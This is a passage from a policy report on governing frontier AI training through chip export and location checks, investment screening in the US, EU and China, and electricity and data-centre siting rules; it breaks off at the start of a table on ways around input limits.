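A licence that depends on a chip's location is hard to enforce if nobody can check that location after delivery. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills attached to the defence bill, would require exported chips to have a way of showing whether someone has moved them illegally.

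One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip replies using a secret key that other machines don't have. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. That would show that a chip near Kuala Lumpur had not gone to mainland China, though it could be in Singapore. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away, but nothing can make it seem closer as long as the key stays secret.

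The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing, but his account is consistent with the physics, and the method needs no new kind of measurement.

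The bill might not lead to signal timing, because the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, which would give an owner time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

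Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia that is where it should be can still train a Chinese company's model, so location checks and the rental rule cover different things.

### How far the controls have held back Huawei

The main evidence that chip controls work is the gap between Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. McGuire compared their output by multiplying each company's expected number of chips by the speeds in its published plans. The table gives the more generous of two scenarios for Huawei.

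| Year | Nvidia chips | Huawei chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 0.8 million | about 5% |
| 2026 | 6.75 million | 2 million | about 4% |
| 2027 | 10.1 million | 4 million | about 2% |

The other scenario halves Huawei's output, which also halves its share. Public estimates of its 2025 output were even lower, at 200,000 to 400,000 chips. Huawei's share falls even as it makes more chips because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster. Some of the chips Huawei plans for 2026 have a lower TPP than its existing 910C, and it doesn't expect to release one that beats the H200 until late 2027.

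These figures are good evidence of a large gap, since even doubling Huawei's output again would leave it below a tenth of Nvidia's. They are weaker evidence that export controls caused the gap, because SMIC was behind TSMC before the controls began, and McGuire, who argues for keeping them, doesn't estimate what Huawei would have made without them. The comparison also leaves out other Chinese designers, and Google and Amazon on the American side.

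The clearest sign that controls reduce chip output comes from memory. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it couldn't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each 910C chip uses two dies, so Huawei had enough dies for about 750,000 chips. On that estimate, the memory shortage cut Huawei's possible output by more than half within a year of the American control on HBM. Equipment controls take longer to show results because they mostly affect factories not yet built.

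### What exported chips cost American buyers

Controls also affect how many chips are left for American developers. IFP estimated that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, because both use the same type of HBM3e stack. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight:

*100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000*

A B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200, so American customers would lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

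IFP presents this as a maximum. The calculation assumes that memory makers can't produce any extra stacks in response to the Chinese orders. If 200,000 of the 600,000 stacks came from new production, the delay would fall to 50,000 B200s. The calculation also assumes that Nvidia would have used the stacks for B200s, that TSMC could have made and packaged the chips, and that they would have gone to American users. The last assumption is plausible, since about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

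The estimate applies only to new production. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, and selling those would have used no more memory. American buyers had also largely lost interest in buying Hopper chips. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, even though cloud customers were using nearly all of those already installed. IFP therefore found only weak evidence that exporting the existing stock would take chips from Americans, though some might have bought them at the price Chinese customers were paying.

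Nvidia's behaviour in early 2026 supports the argument about new production. It made about 250,000 more H200s, then stopped in March while it waited for Beijing, and reportedly gave the capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin. The two generations compete for factory capacity, but Vera Rubin uses a newer type of memory, so the trade-off is less direct than the simple swap of memory stacks in IFP's calculation.

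### When chips aren't the constraint

Making H200s for China holds back American developers' training runs mainly when chips are scarce. If the developers had no electricity for another 75,000 B200s, or no money to buy them, making the H200s would take little or nothing from those runs. The certification in the January rule adjusts to this, because an exporter can honestly promise that a sale to China won't delay American orders when chips are plentiful, but not when American customers are waiting for them. The certification suits a government that wants to protect American supply, but it does nothing to keep chips from China once Americans have enough.

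For that second aim, the relevant shortage is China's. McGuire judges that China matches or exceeds the United States in electricity generation, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint. So an export limit could still hold back Chinese training in 2029, even if American developers were short of capital by then. But Beijing's import policy can make an American limit irrelevant. While Beijing keeps H200s waiting in Hong Kong, lowering the export ceiling from a million to 900,000 would not change how much computing power anyone has.

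While power or capital is scarcer than chips, a government can expect little from limiting how many chips its own developers can buy. Conditions on buying chips would still work, because TSMC makes nearly all the chips and a developer that refuses the terms has few other places to buy them. For example, the government could require buyers to register large clusters or accept inspections.

Such conditions apply only to chips sold after they take effect, so their coverage depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. If installed capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI projects, and few old chips are retired, new chips will make up 57% of that capacity after one year and 81% after two. If a shortage of capital cut growth to 1.3-fold, the shares would be 23% and 41%. A government that expects capital to become scarce around 2028 would do better to attach its conditions before then, while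 companies are still buying quickly.

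## Screening capital and investment

Many governments restrict who may invest in AI companies, but few have tried to control how much a company spends on training. Inbound screening lets a government review foreign investments in companies at home, and outbound screening limits what its own investors may fund abroad. Governments use both mainly to keep money, technology and influence out of rivals' hands. Neither covers, for example, an American company with American investors, so a government that wants to limit training by its own developers, or attach conditions to it, would need other powers.

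### Who pays for frontier training

Google and Meta can pay for training with profits from their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such profits, so they sold shares to venture funds, technology companies and sovereign funds, which invest a state's wealth. Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. Both developers also rent computing power on long contracts.

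Anthropic disclosed its finances on 26 October 2026 in a prospectus for a stock market listing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and earned $11.6 billion in revenue. That spending covers serving customers as well as training. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after raising $65 billion in May, and that the listing could raise another $100 billion.

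Anthropic's future bills are much larger. Forlini puts its commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Tully adds up seven contracts to reach $630 billion. The company can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion, even if it turns out not to need the computing.

Governments have very different powers over the various sources of this money.

| Source of money | Example | Where a government can act |
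|---|---|---|
| Customers | $11.6 billion in revenue for Anthropic in one quarter | No investment to screen |
| Parent company | Google's spending on its own models | No outside deal to screen, though company accounts show total spending |
| Private share sales | $65 billion raised by Anthropic in May 2026 | Review of foreign investors |
| Public share sales | Anthropic's planned listing | Disclosure rules for listed companies |
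| Suppliers | Potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon | Duties on a few large companies |
| Lenders | $34.5 billion for chips leased to Anthropic | Bank supervision, which reaches private credit funds less easily |
| Computing contracts | Up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029 | Reporting by either side |

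A few companies appear in several of these rows. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, own stakes in it, use its models and compete with it, as Forlini describes. If a government stopped Google from buying more Anthropic shares, Google could still offer credit or charge less for computing. Restricting one kind of finance therefore does little to limit a developer's budget while other kinds remain available.

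### American limits on investment in Chinese AI

The United States began screening its investors' deals in China on 2 January 2025. The U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) sets out the rules, known as Part 850, which apply to Americans and to foreign companies that Americans control. Before investing in a company in China, Hong Kong or Macau, or one closely tied to them, an investor must find out whether the company works on certain AI systems, chips or quantum technologies.

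Treasury bans investment in a company that intends its AI system for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, whatever the system's size. For most other AI systems, how Treasury treats the investment depends on the amount of compute used in training.

| Training compute of the Chinese company's system | What the American investor must do |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Not invest |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP, mainly on biological sequence data | Not invest |
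| More than 10²³ FLOP | Notify Treasury |

According to a LexBlog summary, companies that only adapt someone else's model for their own internal, non-commercial use are exempt. When a deal requires notice, the investor has until 30 days after completing it to tell Treasury, so the notice doesn't let officials approve the deal beforehand.

The training-compute threshold for a ban is about a quarter of what Llama 3.1 405B used, but important Chinese models still fell below it. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, was one of the best openly available models of its time, and training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the company's published figures. Under Part 850, an American could have funded a training run of that size and reported it afterwards.

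Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. According to Mondaq, the Act also covers loans, joint ventures and property leases. *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026) explains that Congress named five sectors, including AI and supercomputing, and left Treasury to set the technical limits within them. Treasury can therefore change a compute threshold without new legislation. Military.com's *COINS Act* (2026) reports that the Act lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it.

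On 22 October 2026 Treasury proposed removing the compute thresholds. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains that the proposal would bar Americans from investing in covered companies that develop any "super intelligence system", the administration's new term for an AI system. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* attributes the change to how fast the technology is changing, which made it hard to identify advanced models by any single measure. The ban would cover anything that runs on a model, including industrial robots and self-driving cars.

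A flat ban won't go out of date as training runs grow, but it blocks many investments that have nothing to do with frontier training. Treasury would also lose information, because investors now have to report some deals with Chinese developers, and those reports would end if the deals were banned.

The proposal has gaps that matter for large developers. According to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026), it applies only to investments above $50,000 and excludes many financial investments, including stock purchases. American funds could therefore still buy shares in a Chinese developer that goes public, as MiniMax did in Hong Kong in January 2026. Buying those shares from another investor gives the company no new cash, but a ready market for its shares makes it easier to sell new ones later.

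Treasury is taking comments until 7 December and must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027, more than three and a half years after President Biden ordered the programme in August 2023.

### Reviewing foreign money at home

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American company. It can also review smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to non-public technical information. CFIUS usually cannot review a foreign fund's small stake if it comes with none of these rights.

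CFIUS has 45 days for a first review and normally up to 45 more for an investigation, then the president has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. Most deals don't reach the president, and CFIUS can approve a deal on conditions, such as denying the investor access to source code. These conditions have to address a risk that the deal itself creates. If Qatar's fund bought a large stake in Anthropic, CFIUS could restrict what the fund learns about Claude, but it couldn't use the purchase to limit the size of Anthropic's next training run.

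The United States may make reviews easier for familiar investors. In February 2026, the U.S. Treasury's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) asked for comments on a programme for such investors and on ways to streamline reviews. Some American companies have become stricter than the law requires. The Business Times' *China investors being shut out* (2026) reports that several American AI companies, including SpaceX, were keeping Chinese investors out of their share offerings.

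In the European Union, national governments decide whether to block an investment. The EU's 2019 screening regulation lets them share information and allows the European Commission to give a nonbinding opinion. In December 2025, negotiators agreed on a replacement that requires every member state to screen foreign investments in certain sensitive fields, including AI. Like CFIUS, the European system applies only when a foreign investor is involved, so it wouldn't cover a French developer that raises all its money in France.

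### China's controls on its own AI companies

China now restricts American investment in its AI companies too. In April 2026, its state planning agency told several private technology companies to refuse American money unless the government approved it, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). Reuters reported that these companies included Moonshot AI and StepFun, which develop large models. The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* notes that no Chinese official confirmed this.

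The instructions were part of Beijing's response to Meta's purchase of Manus, a company founded in China that makes AI agents. China later blocked the purchase. CNA's *China imposes 'national security' rules on overseas investments* (2026) describes new rules, introduced in the summer, that give the authorities broad power over money and people leaving the country. Officials also discussed limits on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups, according to Fortune (2026).

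Since 1 December, Beijing has also been able to retaliate against foreign investors. Kommersant's *Китай ужесточил надзор за зарубежными инвестициями* (2026) reports that the authorities can ban or restrict investment in China by foreign companies that infringe the rights of Chinese investors, and can forbid Chinese companies from doing deals with them. The state planner has explained only vaguely what counts as an infringement, so American investors can't easily tell whether complying with Treasury's rules would expose them to a ban in China.

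### Whether denying money slows a rival

American investors used to take part in a large share of Chinese AI funding. Weinstein and Luong of Georgetown University counted 401 deals between 2015 and 2021 in which at least one American invested in a Chinese AI company. These deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of the investment they found in these companies. Americans contributed only part of that, because the total includes other investors' money.

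American venture investment in China had fallen far below its 2018 peak before Part 850 took effect. Investors were facing a weaker Chinese economy, Beijing's crackdown on its technology companies and the prospect of American restrictions. It is therefore hard to tell how much of any later fall the rules caused. This has been even harder since April 2026, because Beijing has reportedly been telling leading developers to turn down American venture money.

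U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications of investments in Chinese chips and AI during the programme's first 21 months, or roughly five a month. That count can't show whether the ban worked, because it leaves out the deals that investors dropped in response. A better test would compare Chinese developers that used to have American backers with similar ones that didn't, to see whether the first group raised less money or trained smaller models after 2025.

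Even if a ban cuts off American money, its effect on training depends on what else the developer lacks. Suppose a Chinese start-up has $600 million, and an American fund offers it $400 million more. At $40,000 per chip, including servers and buildings, the start-up could afford 15,000 chips without the American money and 25,000 with it. A ban on the investment would shrink its largest training run by 40%. But if export controls limited the start-up to 12,000 chips, it would buy that many with or without the American money, and the ban would not affect the size of the run.

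The second situation is probably more realistic for leading Chinese developers at present, since DeepSeek's main complaint is a lack of computing power. High-Flyer, the hedge fund of DeepSeek's founder, paid for the company's early models, so Treasury had no American investor to stop. The Chinese state can also replace foreign investors. In January 2025 it set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion.

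Treasury says its programme is partly aimed at the "intangible benefits" that come with American investment, such as advice, introductions to customers and employees, and a reputation that attracts other investors. A Chinese state fund would struggle to replace an American venture firm's contacts in San Francisco. However, nobody has shown that such contacts measurably affect the size or quality of a developer's models. They probably matter more for selling a product abroad than for training a model.

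### Manus, where screening mattered

Manus is a better example of what screening can do, because it was small and depended on outside investors. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan and launched its AI agent in March 2025. Two months later it raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture firm Benchmark (China Money Network, *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules*, 2026). The US Treasury started looking into the investment.

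Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, where it was no longer clearly a Chinese company under the American rules. Rhodium Group says Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move. The rules therefore drove a promising company out of China without keeping American money away from it. The new proposal's criteria include where a company mainly does business and whether anyone in China can direct its management, which would make such a move less useful.

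Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion in December 2025. The Chinese authorities ordered Meta to undo the deal the following spring, even though Manus had moved to Singapore. By August, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), Manus was deleting some users' data and returning to independent operation.

Together, the two governments influenced where Manus was based, who could own it and how it could raise money. They probably had little effect on frontier training, because Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude.

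### Anthropic, where screening barely matters

If CFIUS had blocked every foreign investor in Anthropic's May 2026 round and no American had replaced them, there would have been no immediate effect on Anthropic's training runs. Even if the entire $65 billion had come from abroad, Anthropic would still have had $57 billion. With no revenue, that would pay for about a year of computing, even if its quarterly computing bill kept growing fourfold a year from $5.6 billion. Anthropic does have revenue, and it generated about $3.45 billion in cash after capital spending in the first half of 2026.

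The effect could grow. Anthropic's commitments are more than eight times what it raised in May, and few investors can supply that much money. A government might therefore expect capital to become easier to control as training gets more expensive.

A developer that needs hundreds of billions of dollars has to turn to large suppliers, bond markets and stock exchanges, all of which are easy for a regulator to find. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts 22 banks working on Anthropic's listing. But the investors behind those banks include thousands of funds around the world, and if one declines to buy, another can. A rule would work much better if it applied to the companies that arrange the finance rather than the investors who provide it, because the arrangers are fewer and know what the money is for.

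### Setting terms for training at home

A government that wants to influence its own developers would need a rule that applies whether the money is foreign or domestic. The most useful first step would be to make developers report large computing contracts. Officials would then know a developer's computing plans years before the chips are running and have time to prepare.

A regulator could use the value of a deal to estimate how much computing capacity it buys, as Anthropic's deals with SpaceX show. They are worth up to $120.5 billion between mid-2026 and the end of 2029, or about $34 billion a year. At a cost of roughly $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, that would pay for up to about four gigawatts, or less after SpaceX's profit. Four gigawatts would be about twice OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

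The public knows about these contracts only because Anthropic decided to list its shares. OpenAI isn't expected to list until 2027, and a developer that stays private may never have to publish anything similar. A prospectus is also meant for investors, who care more about costs than about what a training run could do. A rule written for AI governance would require companies to disclose the number and type of chips, their location, the start date and who may use them. Because Google doesn't need a contract to train on its own chips, the rule would also have to cover large amounts of computing that a company assigns to its own AI teams.

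Governments could also attach conditions to money they provide. The United States did this with the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories if the companies agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. A government could also guarantee loans for data centres on condition that developers using those centres accept inspections or safety tests.

The more the subsidy is worth to a developer, the stricter such conditions can be. Lenders to Anthropic's building programme charged 2.75 percentage points less on the part of the loan that Broadcom backed than on a riskier part that it didn't. If a government guarantee made the same difference, it would save a developer about $275 million a year on a $10 billion loan. A developer that expected the conditions to cost more than that would borrow elsewhere, and Anthropic could use its own cash. The guarantee would become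 more attractive if capital grew scarce, as it may around 2030, because lenders would then charge more for risk or refuse to lend.

A stricter option is to make the conditions compulsory for private finance as well. For example, a government could forbid banks and suppliers from financing a large cluster unless its operator had registered it and accepted inspections. This would cover developers that depend on Broadcom's credit or on bank loans, but not a company that pays from its own profits. The United States would need new legislation to do this, since neither CFIUS nor the outbound programme gives Treasury this power.

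A direct limit on spending would be the hardest to maintain. Because a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year, a developer held to $16 billion could train a model about 30% larger a year later, and more than twice as large after three years. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit to stop training runs from growing.

Timing matters for all of these measures because developers commit money years in advance. Anthropic's computing contracts last between one and 20 years, and some don't start until 2031. If a government imposed a spending limit in 2029, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers for computing it could no longer use, and would have a strong reason to fight the limit in court. Conditions on new contracts would avoid that problem, but they would not cover contracts signed earlier.

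## Using electricity supply and siting rules

A developer can raise money in dozens of countries, but its chips need a physical site with electricity. A large data centre needs land, permits and a great deal of electricity, and public authorities have some control over each. They seldom use that authority to govern AI. Grid regulators want to prevent blackouts, and towns worry about noise, water and air pollution. Still, a government that wanted to influence training through electricity could learn from their rules what is possible.

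### Conditions, reports and caps

Some grid connection rules already apply specifically to very large electricity users. Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers new connections of 75 megawatts or more. These customers must disclose whether they are seeking a similar connection elsewhere in the state, and the grid operator can make them cut their demand in an emergency. A legislature could use a law like this to deny connection to any data center operator that won't disclose who trains models at the site or let inspectors in.

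Public land has come closest to serving this purpose. President Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 2025 offered federal sites for large AI data centres. Companies that leased them would have had to meet security standards and help evaluate the national-security risks of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order six months later. The order that replaced it also offers federal land, but its aim is to speed up permits.

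Reporting duties are more common. Since 2024, data centres in the European Union with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy use every year. The United States may soon have a register of large sites. In its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) gave NERC, which writes reliability standards for the American grid, until 31 December to propose standards for "computational loads" and criteria for registering the companies responsible for them. The draft standards reportedly cover loads of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC reportedly sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational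 Load Reliability Requirements*).

The strictest option is to cap or suspend new sites. In November 2026, voters in Trenton, Ohio, banned data centres that need more than 25 megawatts (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). Meta needed slightly more than 25 megawatts to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

In the United States, FERC regulates transmission between states, the states oversee sales to customers, and local governments decide what companies may build. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, proposed cutting power to large users that hadn't brought new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026. It found that the cuts intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). A national AI rule that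 relied on grid operators would probably need new legislation to avoid the same objection.

### Easy to find, hard to see into

A large data-centre campus is a good target for regulation because it takes years to build and its owner can't hide or move it. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Stargate, OpenAI's programme of American data centres, had 0.3 gigawatts running in Abilene, Texas, out of more than nine expected by 2029. Officials therefore have time to set terms for most of those sites before the chips start running.

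The location of a campus doesn't show what it is used for. The definition in FERC's order counts any demand from "information technology equipment", including storage and networking hardware. NERC (2026) lists AI training, cryptocurrency mining and traditional data centre work as examples of the same kind of load. The proposed register would therefore include many sites that never train a model. It would also include sites big enough for substantial training runs, since 50 megawatts is enough for about 36,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

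A site's electricity meter gives only hints about whether a large training run is under way. Chips in such a run often pause together to exchange results, which can make the site's demand swing sharply. But batteries and software can smooth out the swings, and grid operators have good reason to want this. A regulator would learn more by asking the site's operator what the chips are used for and checking the answer against the hardware and the customer contracts.

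The law can separate AI from other computing. Trump's order on permits defines a data centre project as one with more than 100 megawatts of new demand for AI training, inference (running a finished model), simulation or synthetic data. This definition works for speeding up permits because companies want to qualify. If it also triggered a limit on power, they would have a reason to describe their plans differently. The definition also covers both training and inference, and an operator can switch the same chips between them.

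A general freeze on new sites would be a slow way to limit the largest training runs. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, while the largest runs that year used a little over 0.1 gigawatts. If the power used by a run kept growing 2.2-fold a year, a single run would need all of that 1.9 gigawatts in about three and a half years. The freeze would constrain OpenAI earlier, partly because one run might not be able to use all the sites, but the company could cut back other work before limiting its largest runs.

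### What a fixed limit allows over time

Even a power limit that constrains a developer at first will constrain it less each year, because chips become about 40% more energy-efficient annually. Suppose a government limits a campus to 100 megawatts, and the owner fills it with H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. The table shows what happens if the owner refits the whole site with the most efficient chips every year, assuming training runs of 100 days at 40% utilisation.

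| Years after the limit starts | H100-equivalents at the site | Largest run (FLOP) | Limit that would hold computing constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 100 MW |
| 1 | 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 71 MW |
| 2 | 140,000 | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | 51 MW |
| 3 | 196,000 | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 36 MW |
| 5 | 384,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 19 MW |

After three years, the site can do 2.7 times as much computing with the same power. To prevent that increase, officials would have to cut the power limit to 36 megawatts.

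Few owners would replace all their chips every year, since a new set for the site would cost about $2 billion. If the owner instead gave a fifth of the power to new chips each year and retired the oldest, the site would eventually have about 57% as much computing capacity as one full of the newest chips, but its capacity would still grow by 40% a year.

The limit would still slow a developer down considerably. Epoch AI and EPRI expect training compute to grow four- to fivefold a year, while a developer confined to this site would manage 1.4-fold, plus whatever it gained from longer runs. A power limit loosens somewhat faster than a spending limit, which lets compute grow about 1.3-fold a year, but either would severely restrict a developer that couldn't get around it. A legislature could write the annual reduction into the law from the start, but it would have to guess how fast chips will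 improve or let an agency adjust the schedule.

### Local bans and the lawsuits against them

Trenton's vote was part of wider opposition to data centres. Giella reports that American voters favoured limiting them in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on 3 November, approving 27 that restricted or opposed development and rejecting 13 that would have helped it.

The ban in Trenton came after the city had approved a 250-megawatt project by Prologis, a property developer. Prologis had held a zoning certificate since December 2025 and says it had spent more than $42 million. It sued on 12 November 2026, arguing that Ohio law protects a project once the city has issued valid permits and the developer has spent heavily relying on them. On the same day, planners in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, approved a data centre under their old zoning rules because the application predated the new ones.

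Temporary bans on data centers have had mixed results. One Texas county withdrew its moratorium after a developer sued for $100 million (The Gilmer Mirror, *Texas county rescinds its data center moratorium after $100 million lawsuit*, 2026). In Logan County, Illinois, the board approved a 12-month pause in May 2026, but the local state's attorney declared it invalid, so a $5 billion project was again due for a vote (Olsen, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*, 2026). Gibraltar, Michigan, faces a suit from the developers of a 100-megawatt project (Allnutt, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*, 2026). DeKalb County, Georgia, faces a $30 million claim from a company that says officials had promised it could build (WSB-TV, *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium*, 2026).

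Developers can lose lawsuits over data center moratoriums. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one partly because the developer was inconsistent about what property right it was claiming, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The judge dismissed it without prejudice, so the developer may be able to refile. Even if a rule is defensible, a small county may drop it because it can't risk losing $100 million.

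State or national legislation would answer the common complaint that local officials exceeded their authority. It wouldn't resolve the constitutional claims that Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums* mentions, such as violations of due process and equal protection. A government that expects to need AI rules later would do better to require in the original permit that the owner comply with future rules on reporting and inspection. The owner would then find it harder to argue that those rules took away something it had already been granted.

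Projects also fail without a formal ban. The property company QTS cancelled Digital Gateway, a planned complex in Virginia. In *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, Hsiao (2026) takes the cancellation as a sign that land, power and local support may now matter as much as chips. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports that Google halted work on two sites in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may materialise in the near term. Permits explain only part of this shortfall, because builders are also short of workers and gas turbines.

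### Ways round a power rule

A developer that can't get a grid connection may generate its own electricity. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes how Elon Musk's company xAI rented portable gas generators in Memphis because the wait for grid power was too long. The generators cost much more to run than a large power station. ExxonMobil has announced 1.5 gigawatts of gas plants that would supply data centres without connecting to the grid. A rule that applies only to grid connections would not cover such sites, and NERC's proposed standards probably wouldn't either.

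Data centres that generate their own power would still need permits. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle. The company responded with a force majeure notice, a legal step to protect itself if events outside its control delayed or ended the project. Gas turbines are also scarce. CSIS estimated in early 2025 that a project ordering a turbine then was unlikely to be running before 2030. A government can close most of the gap left by on-site generation by counting all the power a site uses, whoever generates it, and attaching its conditions to the data centre's permit.

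Training can move more easily than services that need to be close to their users. According to CSIS, training sites were already going to states that could supply power sooner, and Louisiana and Mississippi had attracted multi-gigawatt projects although they previously had almost no data centres. A strict rule in Virginia, where the wait for power had reached seven years, could therefore push a training run to another state without reducing its size.

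Companies can also avoid these rules by building abroad. Singapore largely stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, and developers built many of them in neighbouring Johor, Malaysia, where land was also cheaper. Export rules for advanced chips would make this harder for an American developer. OpenAI and its partners, for example, announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, but they need American permission to fill it with Nvidia's chips. Power rules would then depend on chip export rules to stop developers from leaving. To keep training at home, officials would have to refuse export licences to their own country's companies or attach the same conditions as a domestic permit.

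Developers can also avoid a limit on each site by spreading training over several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, although it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. A limit on each developer's total power would be harder to avoid, but officials would need to know who was using every rented building.

### Restricting what governments want to speed up

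The US government is trying to get data centres more power. In June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for connecting large users or propose new ones within 60 days. It wanted them to study applications faster and accommodate data centres with their own generation. The orders didn't change any rules by themselves (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). According to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026), they also went less far than the Trump administration had wanted. In a Department of Energy statement (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright welcomed the orders as part of an effort to "remove barriers" and bring new power online faster. The grid operators filed their proposals in November. PJM now wants to study new power stations and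 large users together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

A cap on power for AI would work against all of this. The energy department would be trying to connect sites that another agency was trying to keep small, and companies suing that agency could quote the department. Local voters might support the cap, but mostly for reasons with little to do with the models, so some of that support could disappear if a developer promised quieter cooling and lower household bills.

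China has combined plentiful power with conditions on its use. In 2022 its government designated eight regions as national computing hubs, several of them in the west, where electricity is cheaper. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, while sites with Nvidia chips didn't qualify. Beijing wants companies to buy domestic hardware, but a government could offer the same discount in return for safety tests or inspections.

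An American version could offer faster grid connections instead of cheap power. A gigawatt of idle hardware loses about $6 billion in value a year, so a developer that already has its chips gains about $3 billion by connecting six months sooner. The developer would probably accept inspections in exchange for a place near the front of the queue, and the energy department would have no reason to object.

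The offer is worth most while power is scarce, and forecasts of scarcity can change abruptly. PJM had planned to buy 6,800 megawatts of new generation to serve data centres. By November 2026, after local utilities lowered their demand forecasts, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought the purchase could be as small as 630 megawatts, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). If connections became easy to get, developers would have little reason to accept inspections in exchange for a faster one, and a government that still wanted inspections would have to make them compulsory.

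## Finding where a rule on one input leaks

When a government limits one input, developers look for other ways to do the same training. In leakage, the regulated activity continues where the rule doesn't reach, as when a developer builds in a state without a power cap. In substitution, the developer makes up for the limit by using more of an unregulated input or better methods. The rule's designer can look for both before it takes effect.

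### Tracing the routes

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 H100-equivalents for a training run, and an export rule leaves it with 40,000. The designer needs to estimate how much of the missing 60,000 the developer could make up, how soon and at what price. There are five places to look.

| Route | How soon it opens | What it costs | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
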